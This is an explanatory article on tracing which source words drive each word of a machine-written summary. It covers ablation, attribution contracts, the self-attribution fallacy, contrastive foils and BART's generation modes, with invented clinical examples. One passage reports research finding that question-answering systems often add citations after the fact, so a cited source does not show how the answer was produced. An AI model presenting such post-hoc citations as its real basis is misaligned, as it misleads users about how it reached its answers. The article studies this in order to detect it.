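# Explaining Which Source Words Drive Each Word of a Machine-Written Summary: Ablation, Attribution and Their Use in Clinical Summarisation

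## How a summariser chooses each word, and what it means to explain one

A neural summariser is a language model that takes in a document and writes a shorter text about it, one word or piece of a word at a time. The summary usually reads as if someone had picked out the document's main points, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it contains them. Some of its words come from the document, while others come from patterns the model learned in training or follow from the words it has just written.

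The model BART (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) summarised a BBC article on a London election with a sentence that begins "David Cameron has urged Londoners to vote for the Conservatives in the mayoral election" and continues with Cameron saying that Labour's Sadiq Khan is "Jeremy Corbyn's man". Xu and Durrett (2021) use this sentence in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* to ask where each of its words came from. The lines of the article that they print don't include the names Cameron or Sadiq, only "the prime minister", who is speaking at a rally, and "Mr Khan". The Conservative candidate, Zac Goldsmith, makes the remark that the summary attributes to Cameron.

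The model may have produced "Cameron" by combining "the prime minister" with what it learned in training about who held that office. Or it may have produced "Cameron" because that word tends to follow "David" in British political news. Comparing the summary with the article cannot show which explanation is right, because both fit the two texts equally well.

### From source and prefix to a probability

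A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or word pieces. The document is the source, and the part of the summary already written is the prefix. At each decoding step the model takes both and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(y_t \mid \text{source}, \text{prefix})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. When someone asks where that token came from, it is the target token of the explanation.

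Some rule then has to pick a token from the distribution. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Lewis and colleagues use beam search, which keeps the five most promising partial summaries and extends each of them. Either way the chosen token joins the prefix and the step repeats, so the probability of a whole summary of $T$ tokens is a product:

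$$p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid \text{source}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid \text{source}, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the prefix at step $t$. A three-token summary whose tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 would have a probability of 0.36. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is why methods that explain a phrase or a sentence usually add up the log-probabilities of its tokens.

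This loop makes a summary harder to explain than a spam filter's decision. A classifier gives one output for one input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) points out that each token a summariser generates is both an output and an input. "Cameron" is a word to explain at one step, then becomes part of the explanation for the next word. This may be what happened with the Corbyn remark, because once Cameron is the subject of the sentence, whatever follows "saying" grammatically becomes his words, whoever said them in the article.

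### Two architectures

BART processes the source and the prefix in separate parts of the network. The encoder turns each source token into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on all the tokens before and after it. The decoder generates the summary from left to right, using self-attention to draw on the prefix and cross-attention to draw on the encoder's vectors. Both kinds of attention take a weighted average of vectors, with weights that the network computes afresh for each token.

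Lewis and colleagues trained BART in two rounds, and both can have lasting effects on the words it chooses. In pretraining, they masked stretches of text, shuffled the sentences and had the network reconstruct the original, using 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web text. They then fine-tuned it on pairs of articles and summaries. They also note that if the corruption removes everything from the source, BART amounts to an ordinary language model. This helps in tracing a word, because BART can still continue a prefix when its encoder is empty, and the continuation indicates what the model would have written without the article.

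Most current large language models instead use a decoder-only design, which *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes as dominant. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that these models drop the encoder and the cross-attention, and pass everything through a single stack of layers that predicts each token from the tokens before it. The user's instruction, the source and the prefix all lie in one sequence. The formula above still holds, with the instruction as a further condition, but the network no longer marks where the source ends. Anyone explaining a summary therefore has to specify which tokens belong to the source. Otherwise, a method that scores "the input" will score the instruction and the summary so far along with the document.

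The older encoder-decoder design may still be useful. Zhang and colleagues compared the two designs at sizes up to about 8 billion parameters and found that, after training to follow instructions, encoder-decoder models did as well or better on various tasks and ran more efficiently. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) likewise considers them useful where input and output are clearly separate texts, which is true of summarisation.

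### What an outside user can see

Explanation methods differ in how much access to the model they need. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) deals with the case of least access, in which the user sees only the text the model produces. The user can still alter the source, have the model summarise it again, and measure how similar the two summaries are. A sentence mattered if deleting it changes the summary a great deal.

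Output probabilities allow a more precise measurement. The user keeps the original summary fixed, removes part of the source, and measures how far the probability of the target token falls. Occlusion and *ContextCite* both work this way. However, some interfaces report probabilities only for the text the model has just written. If the model writes something else when the source is altered, the probability of the original token is unavailable.

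Computing gradients or attention weights requires access to the model's parameters. A gradient measures how sensitive the target token's probability is to a small change in each input token's vector, and computing it means running calculations backwards through the network. Part of Xu and Durrett's two-stage method compares the summariser with the same model before fine-tuning, so it can be used only if both versions have been released.

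Many people now reach their summariser only through a company's interface, and these interfaces have tended to become less useful for explaining summaries. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) ran its experiments on commercial interfaces that still returned a log-probability for each token. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted an error message for the GPT-5 series saying that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and leaves that field of the reply empty, according to the company's documentation page *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

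The same interface does not return the "thinking" that recent Claude models produce by default, though Anthropic's native interface can return a summary of it. The model writes this text before the answer and conditions on it at each later step, so a user who sees only the document and the finished summary is missing part of the input.

Text-only methods may lose little by doing without log-probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some of their text comparisons gave explanations closely resembling those based on log-probabilities, although the agreement depended on the model and the task. Gradients have no such substitute, and the evidence about them comes from models whose weights researchers have.

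### The two news collections

Much of that evidence also comes from two collections of English-language news. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced the first, XSum, which was built from 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. Each article opened with a one-sentence introduction, typically written by the article's author. This sentence was removed from the article and used as the reference summary, so a model has to produce it from the remaining text. The second collection, CNN/DailyMail, pairs longer articles with three- or four-sentence summaries that keep much closer to the original wording.

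A summariser can score well on CNN/DailyMail by copying from the article, but on XSum it has to compose its own wording. In XSum, 83% of the two-word sequences in the reference summaries do not occur in the article, against about 54% for both CNN and the Daily Mail. Lewis and colleagues report scores on ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a summary shares with the reference. On CNN/DailyMail, copying the first three sentences of the article scores 40.42 and BART scores 44.16. On XSum, copying the opening scores 16.30 and BART scores 45.14.

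The summariser also has to supply facts that the source omits. One XSum reference summary reports two deaths in an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal, but the lines of the article that Narayan and colleagues print mention only Lisbon and Caparica, not Portugal. This addition is harmless because readers can infer the country from Lisbon. But training on many such pairs plausibly teaches a model to add unstated facts, and some of those may be wrong. Lewis and colleagues report that their XSum-trained model summarised an article about coral reefs off Fiji and attributed the research to a study "in the journal Science", which the article does not support. The model may have learned the phrase from science news, or something in the article may have prompted it.

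### Causing a sentence and supporting it

Ablation and attribution are the two tools for answering such questions. Ablation removes an input, or swaps in a simpler model, to see whether the prediction stays the same. If BART still writes "Science" without being given the article, it did not need the article to predict that word. Attribution scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. The two belong together because attribution scores can always be ranked, so some part of the source will rank highest even when the source as a whole made no difference.

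Researchers use the word "attribution" for quite different things. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) surveys work that traces a text to the model that wrote it, to components inside the model, to training data, or to external data such as the user's input. Tracing a summary to its source falls under external data, but even there "attribution" may mean either of two relations.

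Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named these relations in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Contributive attribution identifies the text that caused an output, and corroborative attribution identifies text that supports it. They define contributive attribution only for training data, as how the output would differ if the model had been trained without a given document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the model's input, where the test takes far less computation because one can delete a sentence and run the model again without retraining it. Corroboration does not depend on the model, since the same passages would support the same summary if a different model or a person had written it.

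A source line can cause a summary sentence without supporting it, as an invented clinical note shows. One line reads "Father: MI at 54", where MI means myocardial infarction, or heart attack. In the summary, this becomes a heart attack that the patient had at 54. Deleting the line removes the false sentence, so the line caused it, but no line in the note supports it. A corroborative search therefore finds nothing, which is a useful warning, while a contributive search finds the line that the model misread.

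A line in the source can also support a word without causing the model to choose it. Suppose the note lists type 2 diabetes among the diagnoses and metformin, a common diabetes drug, among the medications, and the summary says that the patient takes metformin for type 2 diabetes. The diagnosis line supports the word "diabetes", but after "metformin for type 2" the model would very likely have written "diabetes" without that line. It might have written the same thing for a patient who took metformin for some other reason.

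A statement is supported if the source shows it to be true, whatever caused the model to write it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose testing this by asking whether an ordinary reader would agree to "According to P, s", where P is the source passage and s is the statement. The statement must first make sense by itself. A reader cannot judge "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and what time the statement refers to. The test does not check whether the source is right, so a summary that repeats an error in the patient's record still counts as supported.

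A faithful attribution reflects what influenced the model, whether or not it looks sensible to a reader. Attributing the heart attack sentence to the father's history is faithful, though it looks odd. The diagnosis line looks like the right source for "diabetes", but it may not be what influenced the model. Usage of "faithful" also varies. Papers on summarisation often call a summary "faithful" when they mean supported, while *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) requires a faithful citation to be both supporting and causal. The father's line would not meet that stricter standard, because it does not support the sentence.

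Wallat and colleagues studied systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and cite them. Such a system may cite a page stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it used the page, or because it had learned the answer in training and then found a page that agreed. The citation looks the same to the reader in both cases. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were added after the fact. Summarisation is a different task, and a model is less likely to have learned a particular patient's history in training than the capital of Germany. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a plausible link between a sentence and a source as evidence of how the model produced the sentence.

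These distinctions suggest that someone tracing a word should first state the question, including whether the prefix may count as part of the answer, because the same method gives different scores for different questions. They should then test whether the word depends on the source at all. If it does, they can score the parts of the source, and should then check those scores, for instance by removing the highest-ranked tokens and seeing whether the prediction fails. Systems can then use the scores, for example to show a clinician which lines of a record contributed to each sentence of a summary.

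## Stating the question before computing any score

The question "which words mattered?" has several correct answers, and the highest attribution score does not give all of them. Nguyen gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" helped the model predict "noir" by narrowing down what can come next in French. The English word "black" also led to "noir", by supplying the meaning. Someone checking the translation wants to know about "black", while someone studying how the model writes French may care more about "Le chien est".

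The same ambiguity arises in a discharge summary. An invented hospital record has two lines about warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The list of home medications includes "warfarin 5 mg daily". A later line reads "INR 4.2, warfarin reduced to 3 mg", where INR is a blood test that shows how strongly the drug is acting. The model's summary ends with "discharged on warfarin 5 mg", which is the old dose, and the target token is "5".

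### The five parts of an attribution question

Nguyen proposes that anyone reporting attributions should specify five choices, which together form an "Attribution Contract". One is the model score, the number to be explained. This could be the target token's probability, the logarithm of that probability, or its logit (the token's raw score before softmax). Another is the output, which may be a single token, a phrase or the whole summary.

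The contract also specifies which parts of the input may receive attribution, called the eligible features, and which parts the method holds fixed. The model still reads a fixed token at its real value, but the method never alters or scores it. Finally, the contract specifies the generation process. Most summarisers write from left to right, so there is always a next token to explain. Diffusion language models instead refine a whole text over many rounds, with no set order of words, so the question must be about a particular round or the finished text.

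### Three questions about one dose

Suppose first that both the record and the prefix are eligible. The method explains

$$\log p(y_t \mid \text{source}, y_{<t})$$

and scores every token to the right of the bar. The word "warfarin" in the prefix will probably rank high, because it makes the usual warfarin doses likely. That is a correct account of what helped the model predict "5", but it doesn't tell a clinician where the dose came from.

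To find that out, one can explain the same quantity while holding the prefix fixed and scoring only the record. If the method works by removing tokens, source token $i$ receives

$$\log p(y_t \mid \text{source}, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{source without } i, y_{<t})$$

The home medications line should now rank near the top. These scores measure only what the record contributed once the model had written "discharged on warfarin", so they exclude the record's influence on those earlier words.

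The third option is to explain a whole span, such as "warfarin 5 mg", by the record alone. For a span that runs from position $a$ to position $b$, the score is

$$\sum_{t=a}^{b} \log p(y_t \mid \text{source}, y_{<t})$$

Scoring the whole span can pick out lines that had no effect on the dose. Suppose the record also mentions atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that doctors often treat with warfarin. Deleting that line might halve the probability of "warfarin" and leave those of "5" and "mg" unchanged. The span's score would fall by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, while the score for "5" alone would stay the same.

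Nguyen adds that after altering the source, one should rescore the summary's original wording. Having the model write a new summary from the altered record answers a different question, namely how the summary would change. Users who see only the model's text can answer only this second question.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a fully stated question. It keeps the response fixed, replaces the chosen source tokens with the end-of-text token, and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. It then divides the resulting change in the response's log-probability among the replaced tokens. A token gets a negative share if it made the response less likely.

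Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, explain the same kind of summed log-probability but exclude punctuation and formatting marks from attribution. This reduces noise in the multiple-choice questions they study, but it could be a poor choice for clinical notes, where the question mark in "?PE" means that a pulmonary embolism is suspected rather than confirmed.

### The self-attribution fallacy

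Nguyen's main warning concerns a summary that contains an invented fact. To find out where the invented word came from, someone runs an attribution method over the source and the partial summary together. The words just before the invented one receive most of the attribution and the source receives little, so they conclude that the source had nothing to do with the error and that the model was only continuing its own text.

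Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The scores show which of the available words helped predict the next one, but the person has read them as showing what in the source led to the invention. Their conclusion could still be true, but these scores cannot establish it. In the warfarin summary, "discharged on warfarin" could receive most of the attribution even if the "5" came from the home medications list.

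The two explanations call for different repairs. If the model was following its own text, one would change how it generates summaries. If it was relying on an out-of-date medication list, one might label the list more clearly or remove it from the input. Investigating the second possibility requires holding the prefix fixed and scoring the source.

### How much the choices change the ranking

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, using the first 120 validation questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset. The model wrote answers of up to 16 tokens, and Nguyen scored the input with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. When every token could receive attribution, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total absolute attribution, the question 25%,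 and the system prompt, which holds general instructions, 10%. The remaining 36% went to chat-formatting tokens, largely to a start-of-text token that tends to absorb attribution though it carries no content.

Nguyen then held the model's own tokens fixed and scored only the prompt. This removed the answer tokens from the list and also changed the order of the prompt tokens. The old and new rankings of prompt tokens had a rank correlation of only 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order, and just over half of the top five tokens stayed in the top five.

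Integrated gradients fades an eligible prefix in together with the prompt, so it measures the prompt's effect partly while the prefix is faint, whereas a fixed prefix is present in full throughout. Someone using this method therefore can't switch between the two questions by hiding some of the scores. They could with a method that removes one token at a time, because everything except the removed token is always in place.

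The choice of model score had a similar effect. Nguyen explained the same tokens by their logit, their log-probability and their probability, and compared the resulting rankings of prompt tokens:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

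The last row is surprising, because a token's probability and its log-probability always rise and fall together. Their gradients are related by

$$\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$$

At any single point, this multiplies all the scores by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. But integrated gradients adds up gradients at many points along a path, and $p$ changes along that path. Explaining the probability gives more weight to the points where $p$ is higher, which can reorder the input tokens. Again, removing one token at a time avoids the problem, because the removal that lowers the probability most also lowers its logarithm most.

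*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) explains that adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the value of a single logit is partly arbitrary. In GPT-2, an older language model, the target's logit is around −100, and a method that divides that number among the input tokens mostly explains the arbitrary part. The paper instead measures the target's logit relative to the average logit over the vocabulary, or to the logit of a particular rival token.

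Nguyen's figures come from short answers to factual questions, not from summaries. The model had no document to read and at most 15 of its own earlier tokens, whereas a clinical summary may draw on thousands of source tokens and be hundreds of tokens long. The 29% figure could be much higher or lower for clinical summaries. All the results also rely on integrated gradients, which are less reliable on OLMoE because it sends each token through a changing selection of subnetworks. Still, the experiment shows that unstated choices can change which tokens score highest, and there is no obvious reason why summaries would be different.

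### Scoring only the source

Xu and Durrett recommend scoring only the source when explaining a summariser's choice of word. They argue that recent words are always relevant to the next one, so including the prefix (the summary written so far) tends to make the explanation less clear. This is sensible advice for someone who wants to know which line of a record to check. The word "warfarin" in the prefix always helps to predict the dose that follows, but a clinician learns nothing about the patient from that.

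Source-only scores, however, cannot show how much the model relied on the source compared with its own text. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured this for English-to-French translation by dividing the influence on each word between the source and the prefix, with the two shares adding up to one. The source's share fell as the translation grew longer. When they gave the model a random French prefix, even a single token, the source's share dropped sharply at all later positions. The model was then largely continuing the French and neglecting the English. Scores that exclude the prefix would miss this drop, because some English word would still rank first.

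Summaries by large language models may drift in a similar way. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, divided long summaries into five equal parts and used a language-inference model to check how well the source supported each part. For summaries by Llama 3.1 8B of Wikipedia texts about 8,000 tokens long, the average support score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. As the output grew, this model's attention to what it had already written also increased. Mistral 7B, which mostly showed no such decline, spread its attention more evenly. This is only a correlation, and attention weights are an imperfect measure of influence, but it is a reason to check the prefix when an error comes late in a long summary. Source-only scores also miss any influence a source line has through an earlier summary word, as Walker and Ewetz (2025)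 point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*.

A user may not notice that software defaults can determine which question they are asking. According to its documentation, Inseq, a toolkit for explaining generated text, has different defaults for the two main architectures. With an encoder-decoder model such as BART, it scores the source and adds the prefix only on request. With a decoder-only model, it scores everything before the target. A researcher who replaces BART with a current decoder-only model and keeps the default settings will therefore switch from the source-only question to the one that risks the self-attribution fallacy.

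### Why this word and not that one

Even a source-only question can be too broad. Asking why the model wrote "5" means asking why it wrote a number, why it wrote a plausible dose of warfarin, and why it wrote this dose rather than another. A clinician who sees the error wants to know only why the model wrote 5 instead of 3.

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) describes a contrastive explanation as answering "why P, rather than Q?", where Q is called the foil. People often have a foil in mind when they ask why something happened, and the explanation they get may assume a different one. Naming the foil prevents that misunderstanding and rules out many irrelevant factors.

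*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applied the idea to language models. GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", and ordinary attribution tends to highlight "from", which explains little more than the "-ing". Contrastive attribution highlights "dog" when the question is why the model preferred "barking" to "crying", and "stop" when the alternative is "walking".

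For a method that removes tokens, they take the drop in the target's score and subtract the drop in the foil's score:

$$\big[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $x_{\neg i}$ is the input with token $i$ erased, $y_t$ is the target, $y_f$ is the foil, and $q$ is the model's output for a token, such as its logit. With invented logits, the warfarin example could look like this:

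| Word erased from the record | Logit of "5" | Logit of "3" | Score for "5" | Score for "5" rather than "3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 8 | | |
| "warfarin" in home medications | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| "5" in home medications | 6 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| "reduced" in the later line | 9 | 6 | 0 | −2 |

The drug's name supports both doses equally, so it cancels out in the contrast. The word "reduced" has no effect on "5", so an ordinary explanation would miss it. The contrast shows that "reduced" favours "3" and that the model gave too little weight to evidence for the right dose.

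Using logits or log-probabilities makes no difference here, because the term that turns one into the other is the same for both tokens and cancels:

$$\ell_t - \ell_f = \log p_t - \log p_f$$

where $\ell$ is a logit. A contrastive question thus avoids both the arbitrary constant in the logits and the disagreement that Nguyen found between logits and log-probabilities.

Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive explanations helped people predict GPT-2's choice between two words. Ten graduate students in machine learning were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with a gradient-based explanation and 65.6% with its contrastive version. For explanations based on erasing words, the figures were 63.1% and 64.6%. The advantage was statistically significant but small. In a separate grammar test, which may be more relevant to summaries, contrastive explanations were better at identifying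 the word that determined the correct form. For most methods, the gain was larger when that word was further from the target.

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, found much less benefit from contrastive explanations in text classification. They had models assign short biographies to one of five medical occupations, and asked people to mark the words that showed why someone was, say, a nurse rather than a physician. People marked about half as many words as when they were asked only why the person was a nurse. But the models' contrastive and ordinary explanations hardly differed, and both matched the words people had marked about equally well. The number of alternatives probably explains much of the difference from Yin and Neubig's results. With only five occupations, the foil is nearly implied, whereas a summariser chooses among tens of thousands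 of tokens.

In practice, a suitable foil can be hard to find. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, looked for foils in hundreds of errors by small language models on tests of mathematics, coding, instruction-following and computer tasks. They required that replacing the wrong token with the foil make the model continue correctly. They found a suitable foil in only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the test. A wrong dose is one of the easier cases, because the record contains the right dose. If a summary leaves out an allergy or adds a whole sentence the record doesn't support, there may be no single token to use as the foil.

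If the tokeniser splits the doses "2.5" and "2.0" into several pieces, both may begin with "2", so they have to be compared at the first piece that differs. Choosing the foil before altering the source, as *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) does, helps keep the scores tied to the same question, because the strongest rival may otherwise change from one alteration to the next.

### What to report with the scores

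Anyone who publishes or displays attributions for a summary should state:

- which token or span they explain, and whether they kept the original wording or had the model write a new summary;
- which model score they used, and the foil if there was one;
- which tokens could receive attribution, including how they treated the prefix, the instruction, punctuation and formatting;
- what they held fixed, and what they put in place of any text they removed;
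- which model wrote the summary, how it generated the text, and whether it first wrote any hidden reasoning.

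## Testing whether a word depends on the source at all

Xu and Durrett first test whether the model still predicts a word without the document. If it does, there is little point in asking which line of the document the word came from, so they apply attribution only to words that depend on the document.

### Four versions of the summariser

Xu and Durrett first use the full summariser to generate a summary of the article, then go through that summary one token at a time. At each step, they give the same prefix to other versions of BART and compare the probabilities that each version assigns to the next token.

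| Version | Source it receives | Training | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without source | None | Pretraining only | What general language knowledge predicts |
| Summariser without source | None | Pretraining and fine-tuning | What the habits learned from summaries predict |
| Summariser with part of the source | Selected words or sentences | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Whether that part is enough |
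| Full summariser | The whole article | Pretraining and fine-tuning | The prediction to explain |

After "David Cameron has urged Londoners to vote", the full summariser gives "for" a probability of 0.99 and the language model without the source gives it 0.96, so the article makes almost no difference to this word.

### Measuring the distance between two predictions

Xu and Durrett need a single number for how far two versions' lists of next-token probabilities differ. They use the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences:

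$$D(P,Q) = \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the two versions give to token $i$. The distance is 0 when the lists are identical and 2 when they have no token in common. Half the distance is the amount of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn one list into the other, so a distance of 0.5 means that a quarter of the probability would have to move.

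A more common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Xu and Durrett found KL divergence very unstable with such a large vocabulary. Suppose, for example, that the full summariser gives a word a probability of 0.99. That word adds about 4.5 to the KL divergence if the version without the source gives it a probability of 0.01, and about 13.7 if the probability is one in a million. This difference hardly matters, because the version without the source would almost never write the word in either case. The L1 distance, by contrast, is between 1.96 and 2 both times.

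### The map of generation modes

Two of these distances give each summary token a position on a map. The horizontal axis shows the distance between the language model without source and the full summariser. The vertical axis shows the distance between the summariser without source and the full summariser. Xu and Durrett mark out four regions, which they call generation modes, and count how many tokens of the XSum summaries fall into each:

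| Generation mode | Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Share on XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model-like | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 17.6% |
| Source-dependent | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 69.6% |
| Pre-training | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 2 | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 1.5 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 2.1% |
| Between regions | | | about 8% |

Both versions without the source come close to the full summariser in the language-model-like region, but neither does in the source-dependent region. The pre-training region holds tokens that BART could predict without the article before fine-tuning but not after it, and the fine-tuning region holds tokens it could predict without the article only after fine-tuning. Xu and Durrett chose the boundaries by looking at the map, and report that the exact lines have little effect because many tokens lie in the corners or along the sides.

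Prepositions and determiners (words such as "the") make up about half of the language-model-like tokens. Another 13.5% are nouns, including predictable ones such as "Nations" after "United". Nouns, verbs and proper names are the most common types among the source-dependent tokens, as one would expect, since they convey the content of the news.

### Placing the words of the Cameron sentence

For the sentence about David Cameron and Sadiq Khan, Xu and Durrett print only the probability of each target token, not the full lists. This is enough to limit where the token can lie on the map. Let $p$ and $q$ be the target's probabilities under two versions. The target itself contributes $|p-q|$ to the distance. All the other tokens together have probabilities of $1-p$ and $1-q$, so they must contribute at least $|p-q|$ as well. The two lists also share at least the smaller of $p$ and $q$, which sets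 an upper limit:

$$2|p-q| \;\le\; D(P,Q) \;\le\; 2\,(1-\min(p,q))$$

The published probabilities then give these ranges:

| Word | Language model without source | Summariser without source | Full summariser | Horizontal distance | Vertical distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "for" | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.06–0.08 | 0.04–0.08 |
| "Khan" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0–0.02 | 0–0.02 |
| "mayoral" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.56–0.57 | 1.10–1.98 | 1.12–1.98 |
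| "Cameron" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.96–1.98 | 1.96–1.98 |

Rounding in the published figures could shift these limits by up to 0.02, and Xu and Durrett give two slightly different values of the full summariser's probability for "for" and "mayoral". Neither changes the result that "for" and "Khan" are language-model-like, while "mayoral" and "Cameron" are source-dependent.

BART needed something in the article to write "Cameron" after "David". Given only "David", both versions without the source put the probability of "Cameron" at 0.01, so a learned association between the two names was not enough.

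BART can predict "Khan" without the article once the summary's prefix contains "Sadiq", even though the article mentions "Mr Khan". But it gives the first piece of "Sadiq" a probability of 0.97 with the article and 0.01 without it. BART therefore needs the article to start the name, so the 17.6% share, which counts single tokens, doesn't measure how much of a summary's content is independent of the article.

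"Mayoral" is less clear-cut. Even the full summariser gives it a probability of only a little over half, so the ranges are wide. Xu and Durrett say it draws on a vague combination of information, since the model does not copy the word from any one place.

The map can also mislead because it compares whole lists of probabilities, although the question is usually about one word. If a word has a probability of 0.3 with and without the source, but the remaining 0.7 goes to entirely different words, the distance is 1.4 and the map classes the word as source-dependent. If the source raises a word's probability from 0.05 to 0.25, the distance can be as low as 0.4, so the map may class the word as language-model-like even though the source made it five times as likely. Such cases are probably rare when beam search picks mostly high-probability words. They matter more for models that draw words at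 random, where it is worth also reporting the change in the word's own log-probability.

### Showing the model one sentence at a time

The remaining version, the summariser with part of the source, helps to sort the source-dependent words. Xu and Durrett run it on each sentence of the article separately, together with the prefix, and record the highest probability it assigns to the target in any of these runs.

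On XSum, the quartiles of this highest probability were 0.69, 0.96 and 1.0, so a single sentence could give the target a probability of at least 0.69 for three quarters of the tokens and at least 0.96 for half of them. On CNN/DailyMail the quartiles were 0.95, 1.0 and 1.0, which fits the extensive copying in those summaries.

When no single sentence gives the word a high probability, Xu and Durrett call the case "context-hard". Some of these words combine information from several sentences. For others, the full summariser's prediction was already uncertain, so almost any change to the article shifts it.

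A high score shows that a sentence helps only if the word scores lower with no source. "Khan" would probably score about 0.99 with any sentence of the article, because it has that probability without the article. The probe also tests only whether a sentence is enough to produce the word, not whether the model needs it. If a medical record gives a diagnosis in two places, either line may be enough, and deleting just one may change nothing.

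### Memorised text in the two small regions

The pre-training and fine-tuning regions contain less than 5% of the XSum tokens, but examining them led Xu and Durrett to text that BART had apparently memorised.

Their best-known example of the pre-training region comes from CNN/DailyMail, where such cases are more common. The summary begins "Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie", and the next word is "Jenner". The language model without source gives "Jenner" a probability of 0.99. The summariser without source gives 0.99 to "Min", the start of "Minogue". The full summariser, whose input includes the article containing the name, gives "Jenner" only 0.80. By the limits above, the horizontal distance is about 0.4 and the vertical distance is at least 1.58, which places the word in the pre-training region.

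Xu and Durrett found this confidence suspicious because nothing in the prefix rules out Kylie Minogue, so a model that had not been trained on the story should be less confident. They suspected that the pretraining data contained some of the test articles along with their summaries. To check, they searched OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, for CNN and Daily Mail pages from March to May 2015, a period that covers the validation and test articles. They counted a match when a page shared more than three seven-word sequences with a reference summary. They found matches for 512 of the 11,490 test examples (4.46%) and 442 of the 13,368 validation examples (3.31%). Over 90% of the matches contained large parts of the reference summary.

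This makes memorisation plausible but does not prove it for any particular word. Xu and Durrett could not confirm exactly which pages BART was trained on, and they accept that other knowledge from pretraining, later forgotten in fine-tuning, could explain some cases. "Match" after "Danny Welbeck was named man of the" is in the same region, and a model needs only some exposure to football reports to predict it.

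Some cases may instead reflect a breakdown of the summariser without source. One summary begins "Labour released five mugs to coincide with the Launch of Ed", and the next word is "Miliband", the surname of Labour's leader at the time. The language model without source gives "Miliband" a probability of 0.95. The summariser without source gives 0.94 to "ible", as if the word were "Edible". Because that guess is so poor, the gap between the two versions is weak evidence of whether the language model had memorised the article.

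The evidence for the fine-tuning region is more direct, because Xu and Durrett could count phrases in the training summaries. The phrase "in our series of letters from African journalists" opens 0.5% of the summaries in XSum. The word "from" follows "letters" 49% of the time in XSum's training summaries, against less than 3% in CNN/DailyMail. Across all the fine-tuning cases, the second word of such pairs followed the first an average of 16% of the time in XSum and 6% in CNN/DailyMail. BART also learned smaller stylistic conventions, such as the BBC's way of writing sums of money.

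Other researchers have found benchmark summaries in training data, though they disagree about the consequences. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) searched C4, a large web collection, for the target texts of several benchmarks, including XSum, and found between 1.87% and 24.88% of them almost word for word, depending on the dataset. Some overlap is unsurprising for XSum because its reference summaries are the opening sentences of published web pages. *PEGASUS* (2019), which introduced a summariser of that name, found that 15% to 20% of XSum's test summaries overlapped with C4. But removing them changed the model's ROUGE scores by no more than 1%, and its summaries of the overlapping articles were very different from the human ones, which suggests that a model can be trained on a summary without reproducing it.

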